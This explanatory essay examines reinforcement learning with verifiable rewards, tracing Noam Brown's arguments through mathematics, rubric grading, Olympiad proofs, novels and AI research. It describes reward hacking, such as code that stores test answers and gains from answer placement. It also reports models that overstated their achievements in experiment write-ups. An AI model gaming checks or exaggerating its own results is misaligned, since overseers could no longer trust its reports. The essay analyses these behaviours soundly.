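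In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies appear, but found that choosing well among existing ones can greatly improve accuracy. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. All three versions began at about 80% accuracy on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the single-strategy versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the version with both strategies exceeded 95% because it had learned which to use for each puzzle. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also leans towards the sceptics' view. It concludes that the training changes which outputs a model favours, but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

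*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two. A model can become able to solve problems it could not solve in practice before, without learning any new steps, because small improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 68% of the time will complete a 30-step solution about once in 100,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in 24.

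The dispute is therefore partly about where to draw the line between "rarely" and "never". All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. Brown's argument depends only on the weaker claim that training can make a rare success common.

### Mathematics in late 2026

In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 could solve about three-quarters of the problems in a high-school competition. In his 2026 slides, Brown asked how much people would pay in inference costs for new life-saving drugs and for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with AI came that November, two months after the Navier–Stokes result.

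Brown's argument predicts progress like this, but mathematics has other advantages. Models can pre-train on a vast written record of problems and solutions, the work needs no laboratory, and AI companies have put a great deal of effort into it. Drug development differs from mathematics in nearly all of these ways. Trials take years, which makes data scarce as well as making candidates slow to check. Comparing the two fields therefore can't show how much of the difference in progress comes from how easily answers can be checked.

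The Manufactoria experiment is better evidence of cause, because Sun and colleagues kept the model and the puzzles the same and changed only the reward. All-or-nothing grading failed on its own but worked after a period of partial credit. The puzzles were equally easy for a program to check in both cases, so easy checking was not enough. The check also had to distinguish a bad attempt from a slightly better one, which is close to the last property on Wei's list.

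### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose a programming task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the automatic check tries it on three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns whichever one matches will pass, although it can't sort anything else. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well.

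Milder versions appear in mathematics. Yue and colleagues' trained model answered six very hard AIME problems correctly at least once, but for two of them, it never reached the correct answer through valid reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that some apparent gains came from models learning where to put the answer. The base model's scores rose when they accepted a correct answer in any box in a model's response, not just in the expected place.

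A flawed check does more damage in training than in choosing among finished answers. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers to a hard problem, about 71% of the accepted answers were wrong. In training, each update would make answers like the accepted ones more likely, including the wrong ones. If some kinds of wrong answer pass more often than others, the model will produce more of those, and the verifier will accept more than 5% of wrong answers.

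DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. It used them to make the later DeepSeek-R1 more helpful on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in that training stage, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. Setlur and colleagues had the same problem in a toy experiment when their learned verifier became less accurate on long outputs. They reduced it by giving the verifier more training data.

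For training, a task is easy to verify only if the check is both quick and hard to fool. Checking a completed Sudoku grid meets both requirements, since any grid that passes is a solution. A handful of software tests runs quickly, but faulty code can still pass. Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but a person still has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

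## Tasks where success is hard to check

### Deep Research as an existence proof

Brown was guarded in his 2024 answer to Sequoia Capital about o1 and the humanities, but by June 2025 he was far more confident. He told Latent Space that even established AI researchers often asked him whether reasoning models would ever succeed at tasks where success is less well defined. The question surprised him because OpenAI had already released Deep Research, which browses the web and writes a report on whatever the user asks. There is no formula for identifying the best possible report, yet people used the tool and Brown thought it did extremely well. He called it an "existence proof" that models can succeed without easily verifiable rewards.

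Brown's one condition was that people must be able to tell better output from worse. If they can't, he said, it doesn't really matter whether the model is making progress. As long as they can, success can be very hard to define, or even subjective. So Brown was still relying on a verifier, but he accepted a person's judgement where others wanted a program with an answer key.

A popular product shows that a model can do the task, but it is little evidence of what the training rewarded. Much of a research report can be checked against a right answer, such as a date, a price, or whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. A model trained only to find facts like these might write good reports because it gets them right. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are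 written lists of grading criteria, and a reasoning model graded the responses. So the training went beyond answer keys, as Brown implied, but OpenAI did not publish how much each type of task contributed.

Readers may also be worse judges than Brown assumes, because someone who orders a report on an unfamiliar subject will have trouble spotting a confidently stated mistake. When his interviewer asked about reports that look good but contain mediocre information, Brown's impression was that people do notice the difference. But in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview from the following month, he described professors who had this trouble with earlier reasoning models. When a model couldn't solve a problem, it would produce a convincing wrong answer, and the professors had to read it very carefully to find, say, a flipped inequality.

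### Rewards from written criteria

Even a reliable human judge is too slow to supply the reward directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training. A person who spent ten minutes judging each one would need about 440 working years.

A rubric reduces that work. An expert writes the criteria for a task once, and a model then checks every answer against them. In a simple version, each criterion i has a weight w, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

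reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for telling them to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about symptoms earns 0.7. GRPO can compare that score with the scores of other answers to the same question, just as it compares ones and zeros in mathematics. Rubrics also give partial credit, which got training started on the Manufactoria puzzles.

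Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions and compared it with a model rewarded by a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best rubric method scored up to 28% higher in relative terms (for example, 32 points instead of 25). It also did at least as well as rewards based on reference answers written by experts.

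HealthBench itself grades answers against criteria written by doctors, so the test favours the kind of answer that the training rewarded. A doctor reading the whole response might rank the models differently. An answer also gets no points for anything the expert forgot to list, and a model can learn to mention every item on the list without giving good advice.

AI companies now pay for this kind of grading on a large scale. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that sells them simulated work environments. For a cross-border leveraged buyout, a specialist would supply the documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and the model would practise on them. Like Jason Wei's answer key, the criteria are prepared in advance, but they are a rougher guide.

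### The Olympiad proofs

In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, so no program could check them. Alex Wei, who worked on the model with Brown and Sheryl Hsu, told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists as graders. Three of them marked each proof and had to agree on whether it was correct.

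Brown majored in mathematics, but he said the proofs were too advanced for him to grade. He could only follow how confident the model seemed in its chain of thought, where it wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used question marks when it wasn't. On the sixth problem, after a great deal of computing, it replied that it had no answer. Brown welcomed this, given the professors' complaints.

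Alex Wei said that early signs of progress on hard-to-verify tasks excited the team because much previous reinforcement learning had focused on verifiable rewards. Brown said that the techniques for longer thinking, hard-to-verify tasks and parallel computing were all general, and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. Neither explained how the training scored a proof. It could have used rubrics, a model trained to find errors, or something else.

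A proof is still far easier to judge than an essay or a business strategy. Three medallists can agree about every proof, but editors may disagree about an essay even after reading it carefully. Alex Wei's explanation of why the team chose informal mathematics partly answers this objection. He said that it captured a difficulty found in a very broad set of tasks, and that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formal proof does. "Hard-to-verify" here seems to have meant that no program could grade the answers. The Olympiad result is good evidence that training can succeed on such tasks, but weak evidence about work on which experts disagree.

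### A predicted plateau

In *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong that March, Thane Ruthenis (2025) had instead predicted that reinforcement learning on language models would not generalise much beyond domains with easy verification. Ruthenis thought longer chains of thought, or using one model to grade another, might bring some benefit elsewhere, but only a fixed amount. Ruthenis counted Deep Research, released a month earlier, among the products that largely fitted these expectations, while Brown saw it as proof of the opposite.

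Researchers need tests of work that is hard to grade to tell who was right, and Brown complained to Latent Space that there were too few. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam contain extremely difficult questions, but their answers are easy to mark. Brown thought tests of fuzzier tasks would be harder to build and more expensive to run, but very valuable.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a test of this kind. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

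Going from one project in forty to two in five doesn't look like a small, fixed benefit, so Ruthenis seems to have underestimated how far models would get on mixed professional work. The index doesn't show what caused the rise, though. Models also became better at using software and at working for long periods, and the environments invertedpassion describes may have covered similar work. The underlying claim, that reinforcement learning needs a good check, may still be right if developers made progress by building checks for more types of work.

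### Novels

Writing was one of o1's weaker areas. Brown has used it as a test of AI since 2017, when he said he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. In the interview The Transcript Desk published, he told Chaubard, with about a year and a half left, that his prediction was not looking good. He thought existing models could probably produce such a novel with enough scaffolding (software that organises the work and prompts the model at each stage), though he would be more impressed by a model that needed very little.

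Brown said length is the main obstacle to models writing a good novel. A novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens, and a good one can take a person more than a year to write. He said models can probably already write thought-provoking short stories. That is a reasonable argument for his view, because "thought-provoking" is about as vague a standard for a story as for a novel. If vagueness were the main obstacle, short stories should be nearly as difficult.

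But length makes judging harder too. A reader needs about five hours for 100,000 tokens, 30 times the ten minutes allowed for each answer above. A weak ending may also result from a decision in the second chapter, so the reader's verdict does little to show what the model should change. When Chaubard asked who should find the novel thought-provoking, Brown conceded that it was a fair question.

Training can also narrow what models write. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* that models trained with reinforcement learning keep returning to the same themes and character names. A judge who scores one story at a time could easily miss this, because each story might deserve its high mark and the repetition would be visible only across many stories.

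### When a clear result takes years

Brown told Latent Space that slow tests could be a real bottleneck in fields such as drug development. Researchers can define success for a life-extending drug quite precisely, as longer survival without terrible side effects, but they may have to wait years to measure it. Brown said he knew little biology but doubted that anyone had a perfect simulator of the human body, which might help.

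Vague goals and slow tests need different remedies. Better criteria or more judges can clarify a vague goal, but they don't shorten a drug trial. To get an answer sooner, researchers need a substitute measurement, such as a simulation or an early change in the blood. The reliability of the reward then depends on how well the substitute predicts patient survival. A model that searches thousands of candidates for the best blood result may find one that improves that result without helping the patient.

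Long thinking creates the same delay in AI research. Brown told Sequoia Capital that if a model thinks for a month, testing it takes a month. Researchers can run many tests at once, but they often need the result of one experiment before choosing the next. With month-long tests, they can take only 12 such steps a year, however many computers they have. Brown described this to Latent Space as the strongest case for long timelines, the view that advanced AI will take longer to arrive.

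By September 2026, Brown was worried about how longer tasks would affect safety testing. 许 reports him saying that leading models come out about every two months, while the tasks they can handle may soon last several months. If a model can work for three months at a time, developers can't watch it finish a full-length task before the next release is due.

### Why self-play does not carry over

A game of Go ends quickly, and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players by playing against itself. Brown thinks it will be much harder to get the same result with language models, though he told Latent Space that many people expect self-play to achieve it, perhaps as the last step to superintelligence.

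Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With a suitable learning algorithm, self-play in such a game converges towards a minimax equilibrium, a strategy that on average loses to nobody. In rock, paper, scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. People clearly want such a strategy from a Go program. Brown said the choice is less obvious in poker, because the strategy wins less from weak players than one that targets their mistakes. This approach worked badly in Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate.

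Mathematics has no opponent, so developers would have to create one, for example by rewarding one model for setting problems that another fails to solve. Brown pointed out that the first model could win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, which were very difficult for models at the time but of no interest to anyone. A program can check the answers, but this setup has no check on whether the problems are worth solving.

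In July 2025, Brown called inventing good questions the next hurdle and said he saw no fundamental barrier to it. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

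In 张's report, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten makes a similar distinction between AI research with a measurable target that a model can optimise and open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example is the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford turned to predicting the next token in large amounts of text, a switch nobody would have made on the basis of game scores.

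### Machine-learning research

Brown expects machine-learning research to advance more slowly than mathematics, even though much of it has a measurable target. According to 许, he regards mathematics as limited almost entirely by thinking, while machine-learning research also needs experiments, many of which have to run one after another. Researchers train a model, wait for the result and then decide what to try next. Brown thinks tripling the pace of research would already be enormous, but he doesn't rule out a gain of only 50%, or a tenfold one.

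If experiments take a third of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, instant thinking would make the project three times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require experiments to take no more than a tenth of the time. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Brown accepted that OpenAI would be slower with a hundredth of the computing power, but denied that a company staffed by the world's smartest people would then be 100 times slower.

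Patel is more optimistic because the two fields have different goals. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works and will use one that nobody understands. Working through long lists of ideas, which current models do very well, should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. This is a good argument about goals, but each training run would still take just as long.

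Patel cites a study by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. invertedpassion notes that Anthropic had METR withhold many of the important figures, and that it has a commercial interest in showing acceleration because it is about to go public. Even if METR's conclusion is correct, a doubling is within the range Brown considers plausible.

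In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) reported less encouraging results. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

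The models could run experiments and measure the results, but they still didn't match the human method, so a clear target was not enough. They may have had too small a budget or lacked good ideas, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. They also overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Rewarding such a model based on its own report, without rerunning the experiment, would train it to exaggerate.

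Patel's interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also opened with the question of whether AI research is verifiable enough for models to improve themselves. Patel was sceptical, and Greenblatt argued that it could happen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on LessWrong, agrees with Greenblatt but warns that AI systems doing the research would by default concentrate on what they can measure. A benchmark score is much easier to measure than whether a model will behave safely after release, so research run this way could improve the score for a long time before anyone noticed that safety had fallen behind.
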